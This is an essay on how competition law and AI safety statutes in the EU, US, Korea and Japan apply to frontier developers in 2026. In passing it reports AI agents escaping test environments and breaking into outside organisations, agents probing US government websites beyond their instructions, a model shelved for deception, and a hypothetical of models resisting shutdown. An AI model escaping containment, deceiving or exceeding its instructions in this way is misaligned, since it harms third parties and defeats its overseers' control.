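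Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the consumers relied on executives' public statements and had no leaked emails or secret witnesses. Amodei wrote in an essay that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The consumers treated the essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and used the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. They did not claim that the safety worries were fake, since the 1978 ruling meant they did not need to.

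This evidence is weak, because several weeks of joint work could have consisted of comparing test results, and a company that asks for permission to coordinate may not have started doing so. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that claimants cannot get past the first stage of a case by showing only that rivals behaved alike. The consumers would also have to identify a model that came out late because of the alleged agreement. Still, anyone considering a real pause now knows that a private lawsuit can follow quickly.

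### Sharing information about distillation

American developers also want to cooperate against distillation, in which one company trains a model on another model's answers. A developer in China might open thousands of accounts under false names, put millions of questions to an American model and train on the replies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have each reported large campaigns like this. All three belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body run by Chris Meserole. He testified that American models used to be 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between four and six months.

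Each company sees only the accounts on its own service, so a group that spreads its questions over three services may look harmless on each. The companies could find such groups by comparing network addresses, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts (codes that match when the prompts have the same text). According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), Meserole said that antitrust law had made the Forum's members wary of discussing even how to spot distillation, and that they had not yet discussed ways to stop it.

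That seems more cautious than the law requires. Addresses of suspicious accounts reveal nothing about prices or future products, and a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to an agreement to share them. Agreeing to act on the information is riskier. If three developers jointly cut off a start-up because one of them suspected it of distillation, the start-up could sue them for a boycott. Developers might also agree to offer each new model only to trusted customers for the first months, since a copier needs access to only one developer's service. The Just Security article acknowledges that this could look like an output restriction.

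Distillation creates cheap competitors as well as security problems, so a claimant could argue that the leading developers were protecting their prices. A judge would then have to separate that motive from concern about security.

### Proposed safe harbours

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had included "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to do harm. In February 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines. The research institute RAND and several other organisations asked the agencies to cover AI safety. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) describes the revision as still under way in July, and Just Security reported in August that the agencies had issued no guidance on AI security risks.

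Guidance would reassure companies about the federal authorities but would not stop a private lawsuit. The same is true of a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. These letters often take months, though the department issued several quickly to medical suppliers during the pandemic. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is probably right for testing and information sharing, but less so for a pause.

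Cybersecurity is the precedent that supporters of a new law like best. In 2014 the two agencies announced that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about hackers. Companies remained nervous, and in 2015 Congress wrote an exemption into law. Felstead suggests copying that exemption for AI, or amending the joint research law to permit output limits that reduce a specific risk for a limited time.

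Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 with two members of the House. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act would protect companies that share information, help each other or coordinate delays in developing or releasing AI, if they do so to address a listed risk. The list includes:

- theft or distillation by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran that seriously threatens national security;
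- help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons;
- a substantial loss of the ability to oversee AI or switch it off;
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of the other dangers.

Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay, and prove in court that they had acted in good faith and only to address the risk. The department could still ask a judge to stop them. The four developers in the example could use the Act if they halted training because their models had begun to resist being switched off, but they could lose its protection if an internal email showed that one of them also wanted six weeks to catch up. The Just Security article calls abuse highly unlikely under these conditions, but its writers advised the bill's sponsors and support the bill.

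### Critics who suspect a cartel

Many people doubt that the companies should get any exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, who had opposed withdrawing the old guidelines in 2024, doubted the companies' sincerity because they wanted both safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. A company that hoped to keep out newcomers would want both, but so would one that sincerely feared a race, so the combination is less suspicious than he suggests.

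A pause also helps some companies more than others. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it down. Leaders would keep their customers during a halt, while a challenger preparing a better model would have to wait. Amodei's offer to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic is some evidence of good faith, but cartels tend to collapse because members cheat, so a cartel would also want dependable inspectors.

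Singh has similar worries about Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies early access to its Mythos model so they could repair security flaws. The members included Google and the security company CrowdStrike. Their smaller rivals had to wait and might be more exposed as a result. Singh recommends that such groups ask the Justice Department for a review letter, which could limit how long the exclusive access lasts and what members may do with it.

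The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (17 November 2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI down need special protection. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One pointed to the long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another thought Congress should regulate AI directly instead.

If a statute set the pace, developers would not need to agree on one, so they would need no exemption from competition law. Amodei (2026) moved closer to this position at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which rejected a full pause as neither feasible nor desirable. It proposed legislation with outside evaluators, "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, and rules on the pace of development. In June, Felstead had called action by Congress the cleanest solution but the least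 likely in the near term.

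## Competition law and safety regulation compared

The safety laws of late 2026 mainly require developers to study the dangers of their models, publish how they deal with those dangers, and report incidents to a public authority. They do not govern how quickly companies develop AI, which Amodei wants legislation to do. A company that sells its models worldwide has to consider the EU AI Act, laws in California and New York, and the AI statutes of South Korea and Japan.

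### The EU AI Act and its first test

Anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models "with systemic risk" have further duties, and the Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Training a model under DeepMind's rule of 20 tokens per parameter takes about 120 times the square of the number of parameters in operations, so such a model reaches the threshold at roughly 290 billion parameters.

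Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks they pose to the public, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends.

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk had to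 answer extra questions about Article 55.

The first real test concerns two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during tests. The AI Office asked both companies for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

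Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, as Constantin (2026) notes in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both break-ins happened during tests. The Commission can argue that the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and that Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks from a model's development as well as its use. The companies can reply that they never meant to run a test in the real world, and that Article 55 binds them only for models they sell. If the companies are right, the EU's strongest safety law does not cover the pre-market tests in which their models did the damage.

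### The American, Korean and Japanese statutes

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Under the DeepMind rule, a model trained with that much computation would have about 910 billion parameters, though the law also counts fine-tuning computation. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks they find in using models internally. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

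California's SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law generally counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured, and nobody was. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, thinks the narrower law was a mistake. SB 53 also lost provisions on safety and liability after lobbying by the technology industry, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

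California has not announced a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced it yet. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million and a ban like the one in SB 1047, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version much closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three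 states' laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and to report the results to the science ministry. The ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation. A company that ignores the order faces a fine of up to 30 million won (less than €20,000). The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

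Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and give guidance, but the Act contains no penalties.

### Penalties for a company with €100 billion in turnover

The table shows the largest fine that a frontier developer with a worldwide turnover of €100 billion could receive under each law, converted at about $1.15 to the euro.

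| Law | Ceiling | For this company |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules on cartels and abuse of dominance | 10 per cent of turnover | €10 billion |
| Digital Markets Act | 10 per cent, or 20 per cent for repeated breaches | €10 billion, or €20 billion |
| EU AI Act | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | €3 billion |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | €0.9 million, then €2.6 million |
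| California's SB 53 | $1 million for each violation | €0.9 million for each violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won | Less than €20,000 |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | None | Nothing |

California would have to prove more than 3,000 violations to collect as much as the European Commission could under the AI Act. American antitrust law allows triple damages and sets no cap based on a percentage of turnover.

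In Europe, small companies risk larger fines under the AI Act than under competition law. The competition cap of 10% of turnover exceeds the AI Act's €15 million only when turnover exceeds €150 million. A start-up with sales of €50 million could be fined up to €15 million under the AI Act, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate. For abuse of dominance it could be fined at most €5 million, and a company that small is unlikely to be dominant.

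Authorities have imposed fines well below the ceilings. In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for the restrictions it placed on makers of Android phones. That was 4.4 per cent of Alphabet's turnover the year before, which was about €98 billion, almost the same as in the example. The EU's General Court later reduced the fine to about €4.1 billion. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over advertising technology, about 1 per cent of turnover. At the 0.25 per cent rate of the July 2026 fines under the DMA, the company in the example would pay €250 million.

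Fines above 3 per cent are therefore unusual even in competition law, and courts sometimes overturn them on appeal. In 2022 the General Court struck down fines of more than 4 per cent on the chip makers Intel and Qualcomm. So the AI Act's lower ceiling might not mean lower fines in practice. But the Commission has not yet issued a fine under the Act, and no authority has announced one against a frontier developer under any of the other four safety statutes.

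A penalty's deterrent effect also depends on the cost of complying. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. A developer that spent $1 billion a year on running such models would pay $200 million for monitoring, or 200 times the maximum fine for one violation in California. If fear of a fine were its only motive, the developer would save money by breaking the Californian law. The European maximum of €3 billion is high enough to make complying cheaper, provided the developer expects the Commission to impose fines on that scale.

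### Conduct, speed and the power to stop a model

Safety regulation and competition law cover very little of the same conduct. The AI Act applies when a developer fails to test a model for its ability to help with a cyberattack, even if the company has no market power and its customers are satisfied. Competition law covers exclusion, unfair terms and collusion, whether or not the model is dangerous. Android's certification scheme for rival assistants is a rare case of partial overlap.

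Competition cases are usually slow, but they can be quicker than safety enforcement has been so far. The Commission's WhatsApp order came eight months after Meta changed its terms. The AI Office has taken almost five months since the Hugging Face break-in to consider opening a case. It gained its powers only that August, so it may become faster. It is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its model evaluation unit has 36 staff, while the Commission's competition department has several hundred.

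The American search case against Google began in 2020 and took five years to produce remedies, longer than any AI model has remained among the most capable.

The AI Act gives the Commission the clearest power to stop a product. If the Commission's evaluation of a model finds serious concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Competition authorities can order a company to change how it distributes a model, and in an extreme case to sell part of its business, but none has ordered a company to take a model off the market. California's attorney general can seek only financial penalties.

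Neither body of law offers a reliable way to stop a training run. The Commission might argue that its power to demand "mitigation measures" under the AI Act includes halting training, but that would conflict with the exemption for research before release. Competition law contains no equivalent power. Regulators have imposed deletion orders, the harshest remedy they have used against models, under consumer and data-protection law and after training was over.

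The ban on cartels applies to every company, the ban on abuse of dominance applies only to dominant ones, and the DMA binds only a handful of gatekeepers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic are not gatekeepers, but they fall under the AI Act and SB 53, as do most other companies at the frontier. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained above the European threshold by the middle of 2025, and far fewer above California's.

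The safety laws also have gaps. A company that trains a dangerous model with fewer operations than the threshold escapes most of their duties. DeepSeek's V3, which impressed the industry at the end of 2024, took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a third of the European threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk, but it first has to recognise the danger.

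### What delayed frontier models

The most direct way to compare the two bodies of law is to look for training runs and releases that either has delayed. These are the main delays that companies announced or the press reported in 2025 and 2026, plus the French launch of AI Overviews for comparison.

| Event | Delay | Reason given | Competition-law cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta postpones its largest Llama 4 model, 2025 | Indefinite | Too little improvement | No |
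| OpenAI postpones a model with downloadable weights, summer 2025 | About two months | Partly further safety tests | No |
| OpenAI halts some training, July to August 2026 | Two weeks, longer for its largest planned run | The Hugging Face break-in and signs of dangerous hacking ability | No |
| OpenAI halts training of its latest models, September 2026 | Until it has more safeguards | Agents exceeded their instructions on US government websites | No |
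| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Planned October release cancelled | Deception and acting beyond its instructions | No |
| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model, November 2026 | At least six weeks | Better security and alignment | No |
| Google launches AI Overviews late in France, July 2026 | Nine to sixteen months | "Regulatory blocks" | Probably |

The last row concerns a search feature, not the training or release of a model. None of the frontier developers blamed competition law for any of the other delays.

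According to OpenAI's account of the summer halt, immediately after the break-in the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored this work in stages. It also paused reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model improves through trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, its next model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended its monitoring. The largest run it had planned was still on hold on 18 August.

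The halt was expensive, but it did not stop OpenAI's business. Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). Sam Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the halt would affect later ones (刘, *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, 2026). Some commentators suspected the halt was marketing, or a convenient explanation for a training run that had gone badly, and outsiders can't easily rule this out. But investors were already disappointed by OpenAI's slow growth, so the company had a reason not to pause training.

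In September OpenAI halted training again, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told reporters that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked it to do (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

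Anthropic's delay differed because no incident prompted it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted more time to secure its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and to improve alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from frontier development to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The reassignment is harder to fake than a postponed start date, because those employees would otherwise have been building the next model.

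Safety regulation may have had some influence on OpenAI. SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its own published framework, so ignoring the danger levels in that framework would now break the law. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains such levels, and Astra seemed to have reached one of them. The AI Office also gained its powers midway through the first halt. But OpenAI's account mentions no statute, the Californian fine is trivial for a company of its size, and OpenAI had stopped some work immediately after the break-in, before the AI Office had its powers. Embarrassment, possible lawsuits and the technical evidence are at least as likely to explain its behaviour.

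Political pressure is a weaker explanation in Washington than elsewhere. Condon reports that President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

### The argument for competition law

Companies have reason to take competition law more seriously than any safety statute. The American and European rules have existed for decades, and courts have applied them to some of the world's richest companies. A monopolization case led to the break-up of AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, in 1984, whereas no safety authority has come close to reorganising an AI company.

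Competition authorities can also prove their case more easily in one respect, because they can examine contracts, prices, market shares and records of who had access to what. A safety regulator that wants to withdraw a model has to show that the model threatens serious harm, perhaps before any harm has happened and when the best evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. Rivals and suppliers help competition authorities by filing complaints and supplying documents. People whom a dangerous model might hurt in the future do not yet know it, so they cannot complain in the same way.

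Recent results support the argument. The publishers' opt-out, the WhatsApp order and the Android decision are binding changes to products that reach hundreds of millions of people, while the AI Act had produced only questionnaires by early December 2026.

Competition law could also make the public less dependent on a single company's judgment about safety. If people can easily switch assistants, a developer that ignores a flaw may lose customers. But this only helps with flaws that customers notice. A user is likely to leave an assistant that gives bad answers, but may never learn that it helped a stranger attack a power station.

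### The argument against it

Competition law is a poor substitute for safety regulation because its penalties do not depend on how dangerous a product is. A company that makes a harmless assistant impossible to remove from its dominant phone system could owe 10 per cent of its turnover. If another company sells a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon, at a fair price and in a crowded market, it breaks no competition rule, so competition law gives it no reason to change the model.

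Competition law also overlooks companies without market power. A start-up with 1 per cent of the market could lose control of a model it trains as easily as Google could, and a rule that applied only after the start-up became dominant would come much too late. Company size does matter for safety, because the largest training runs cost the most money, but the amount of computation is more relevant, and the AI Act and SB 53 measure it directly. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside organisations in the summer of 2026, have appeared in European competition cases mainly as companies that could benefit from the orders.

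Competition law may make developers move faster by helping rivals catch up, since more companies near the frontier mean more pressure to release early. A company without close competitors can more easily devote 20 per cent of its computing power to monitoring. On this view, an authority that opens a market to competition may make safety measures harder for every company in it to sustain.

There is little direct evidence of such an effect so far. The search-data and Android orders will not take full effect until 2027 or later, and the leading American developers were only months apart before any of these orders. OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work in 2026 despite rivalry, although both resumed or planned to resume at least part of it within weeks.

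The ban on cartels is a more immediate problem, because it can discourage several companies from stopping together. Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A company acting alone can probably accept a six-week delay more easily than a six-month one, whatever its safety tests find.

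## Side effects of using competition law against AI companies

Besides discouraging AI companies from pausing together, these laws may raise costs for small developers, close parts of the web to researchers, make products worse and provoke trade disputes. They can also protect the leading AI companies from challengers. The evidence is stronger for some of these effects than for others, and competition law is usually one of several causes.

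### Licences and small developers

The French order to negotiate and the British opt-out both encourage Google to pay publishers. If every developer had to pay for content, the largest companies could most easily afford it.

Rob Kelly, a former licensing executive who tracks AI content licensing deals, had found 91 public ones by June 2026. OpenAI had signed 24 of them, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta, and news publishers were the sellers in 48, according to Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026). A former Meta dealmaker told Kelly there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one, so the list probably misses most purchases by small developers.

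By September Kelly had counted 99 deals. In an interview summarised in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), he calculated that News Corp's contract with OpenAI brings in about $50 million a year. That is within the range of public estimates for the computing cost of training GPT-4. A start-up would presumably pay less, because it has fewer users and is a less attractive target for a lawsuit, but it would still need lawyers and time to negotiate each deal.

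The AI licensing market may not keep growing. In October, Pachal (2026) wrote in *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* that the big agreements seemed to be slowing down. A month later, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported another multi-year contract.

Small developers may not need much of this content for training. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how respecting websites' refusals affects a model's performance. They trained one model on a public dataset of educational web text and another on the same dataset without the pages from sites that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025, which made up 8 per cent of its tokens. Across ten tests of general knowledge, the first model averaged 42.5 per cent and the second 42.8. A third, trained without 1,158 news publishers as well, averaged 42.6.

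The researchers think this happened because other websites repeat much of what the missing publishers wrote. The model trained on the reduced dataset was still worse at facts that usually appear in tables or lists, and at resisting false claims. Putting medical pages back late in training noticeably improved the model's medical knowledge, so a start-up building a medical assistant might need licences that the maker of a general chatbot could do without. The models had only 1.5 billion parameters, and the drop in performance might be different for a frontier model.

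Two other projects have gone further than most companies in limiting what they train on. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes an open Swiss model whose makers removed a site's older pages if it blocked AI crawlers in 2025. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources and shows that a developer can train a capable model on such text alone. It also cites an estimate that paying the people who wrote ordinary training data would cost billions of dollars, even at low wages. Compulsory payment for all training data would therefore favour the richest companies much more than the present mixture of free text and occasional licences does.

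The Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?* argues that owners of data have good reason to sell to large and small buyers alike. It cites the 16 laboratories that had produced models better than GPT-4 by November 2024 as evidence of healthy competition. But those laboratories trained mostly on text they had copied for free, so their success does not show how start-ups would fare if they had to pay. In March 2026 the British government reviewed the wider question of how copyright affects AI development in the UK and found "limited and uncertain evidence" of an effect, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin.

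Live answers, for which chatbots look up current articles, are more likely to cause difficulty for small companies. Kelly says the vast majority of deals in 2024 covered training, but that training is now the main purpose of only 40 to 50 per cent. More of the money now buys current articles. A small company cannot replace these with an old dataset, and some newspapers admit only the developer that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Bild*, *Le Monde* and others let in OpenAI's crawlers but refused those of its rivals.

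Collective licences might help small buyers, who could pay a standard fee instead of negotiating with hundreds of publishers. Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*, reported in November that Yahoo was the first customer of such a scheme, the Internet Licensing Collective. Competition law could obstruct these licences too, because publishers who agree on a joint price are competitors fixing a price. American courts have been fairly tolerant of similar licences for music since 1979, when the Supreme Court refused to treat them as automatically illegal.

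### Websites that shut out crawlers

Legal rules give website owners some reason to block crawlers. In the EU, a site that posts no machine-readable refusal can lose its claim, as the Hamburg ruling on LAION showed. The British opt-out does not cover datasets such as Common Crawl's.

Measurements of how often websites block AI crawlers differ widely because researchers look at different sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti read the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared reputable news sites with sites that spread misinformation. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) covers 569 young technology companies in October 2026. The marketing company BuzzStream counted blocking at 100 top news sites, according to Search Engine Journal, and Thunderbit, which sells web-scraping software,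 examined about 7,200 of the 10,000 most visited sites.

| Sites | Who measured | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| Top million | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler |
| Top thousand | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | 25.2% block OpenAI's training crawler |
| Top 10,000 | Thunderbit | 20.3% block at least one AI crawler |
| Reputable news sites | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 60.0% block at least one AI crawler |
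| Misinformation sites | Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 9.1% block at least one AI crawler |
| Top US and UK news sites | BuzzStream | 79% block at least one training crawler |
| Start-ups | Mehri and colleagues | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |

Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* gives a higher figure for top sites, close to 40 per cent. Andrews works for Zyte, another company that sells web-scraping tools. Mehri and colleagues, who sell measurements of how visible companies are in AI answers, found almost no start-ups that refused AI search crawlers. That is plausible, since start-ups use their websites to attract customers.

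Blocking affects the quality of the text that remains available. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared filtered text that Common Crawl collected in 2020 and 2025. The share from news outlets with a strong record of factual reporting fell from 0.46 to 0.26 per cent. The share of text that a model rated as educational rose slightly, from 8.3 per cent before 2022 to 9.7 per cent since. So developers who depend on open data are losing reliable journalism, but the rest of the open web has not become noticeably worse for training.

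When websites block crawlers, researchers lose access along with companies. The EU's text and data mining exception for research does little to prevent this, because many researchers get their text from Common Crawl, whose crawler obeys robots.txt. More than 20 per cent of the educational text collected before 2024 came from sites that were blocking Common Crawl by August 2025.

Archives have been affected too, because publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which keeps copies of old web pages. According to heise online's *Fighting AI training*, 382 news sites in one sample were blocking the Wayback Machine by May 2026, over 50 per cent more than in January. Most were local American newspapers, many belonging to five large chains. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) quotes a journalist in New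 York State who relies on the archive for articles from newspapers that have closed.

The Internet Archive replies in its *FAQ publishers blocking the Wayback Machine* that it limits how quickly anyone can download pages and watches for scraping. Publishers could also block AI companies but not the archive, though a publisher that doesn't trust AI companies to obey robots.txt has some reason to block access to every copy it can.

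The law probably did not cause most of this blocking, which began to rise in the summer of 2023, when OpenAI announced its crawler. Thunderbit found that 88 per cent of German news sites and 80 per cent of French ones block AI crawlers, while no Russian ones do, and it attributes the difference to the legal regime. But BuzzStream's American and British sites block almost as often as the French ones, although neither country has the EU's opt-out rule for commercial text and data mining. Press Gazette's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* quotes the head of search at *The Telegraph*, who gave a simpler reason, that publishers get "almost no value exchange" from AI companies.

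### Worse products, or later ones

On 8 September 2026 Google changed its European search results to comply with the Commission's July decision on self-preferencing. It told the press that the change caused the largest fall in quality in the 29-year history of its search engine (Schwartz, 2026, *Google says DMA changes in EU resulted in worse degradation of search*).

A person searching for a hotel now sees one specialised search service at the top of the page, then two more with fewer details. A row of hotels, airlines or restaurants appears below them, but Google has removed features such as live prices from it. Nick Fox, a senior vice-president at Google, said the changes "degrade the user experience for Europeans" and help intermediaries at the expense of local businesses.

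Some of this is probably true. Someone who used to compare hotel prices on Google's own page may now have to open another site, and a hotel that received direct bookings may have to pay commission to a comparison service. But *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that nobody can verify the claim, because every figure behind it comes from Google. Google also has a strong interest in making the DMA look harmful while it fights other decisions under the same law.

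Google also chose this design itself. In principle, it could have given rival services the same pictures and filters instead of removing features from its own page. Washenko (2026), in *Google will 'degrade' Search in Europe to avoid EU fines*, hints at "malicious compliance", which means obeying a rule in as unpleasant a way as possible. Google did face real pressure to act, since the DMA allows daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, which for Alphabet would be close to €50 million a day.

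An independent test would be fairly easy to design. Fox said that users outside the EU would see no change, so a researcher could compare French and British users before and after 8 September. They could measure how often people repeat a search, how long they take to find a hotel and how much they pay for it. A longer search that ended in a cheaper room might be good for the user even if it scored badly on Google's own measures of satisfaction.

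The September changes concern ordinary results, but AI products have arrived late in Europe, as AI Overviews did in France. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back its AI features from European iPhones because of the DMA's rules on opening its system to rivals. Apple, like Google, decided for itself how much legal risk to take, but European iPhone users still got the features about five months after American users, who got them that October.

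### Tariff threats

Many of the companies Europe fines are American, and the Trump administration treats the fines as unfair trade barriers. When the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025, the president threatened an investigation that could lead to tariffs. That December, the US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including the French AI developer Mistral. So a dispute over platform rules could harm one of Europe's few frontier developers.

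The threats seem to have delayed at least one decision. According to press reports, the Commission planned to announce the Google fine on 1 September 2025 but waited until 5 September after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. The threats did not stop that fine or the decisions of 2026. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890 million fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that Washington was preparing new tariffs when the Commission announced the July penalties.

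Those penalties were far below the legal limit. Trade pressure may have reduced them, or the Commission may have wanted to start modestly because they were Google's first fines under the DMA. The Commission's internal discussions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much each factor mattered.

South Korea conceded more. Its plans for a law on large online platforms stalled amid American objections, and in a joint statement with the United States in November 2025 it promised that its platform rules would not discriminate against American companies. The KFTC can still apply its existing law to Google or Naver, but a Korean equivalent of the DMA has become less likely.

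The charge of discrimination is weaker for the orders on AI than for the fines, because OpenAI could benefit from those orders as much as any European company, and an American judge has also told Google to share search data.

### Terms that forbid customers to build rival models

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models. Anthropic and Google impose similar bans. These terms bar small developers from the cheapest way to build a capable model, which is to buy a million answers from a better one and train on them. Contract law therefore helps the leading developers stay ahead, even as publishers try to use it against them.

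The bans are vague because general-purpose models compete with so many things. Suppose a hospital has an OpenAI model sort 50,000 letters by medical department, then trains its own small model on the results so it can stop paying OpenAI. The hospital has replaced one of OpenAI's services but doesn't sell its model to anyone, and the wording doesn't make clear whether that counts as competing.

An American court would judge such a ban under the rule of reason. Suppliers may usually refuse to help their rivals, and a developer can argue that it would not sell access at all if customers could use it to copy the product. Harm to competition would be hard to prove while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete closely and some developers permit distillation. DeepSeek, for example, explicitly allowed distillation when it released its R1 model in 2025. In July 2024, Meta dropped its ban on using Llama's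 output to improve other companies' models.

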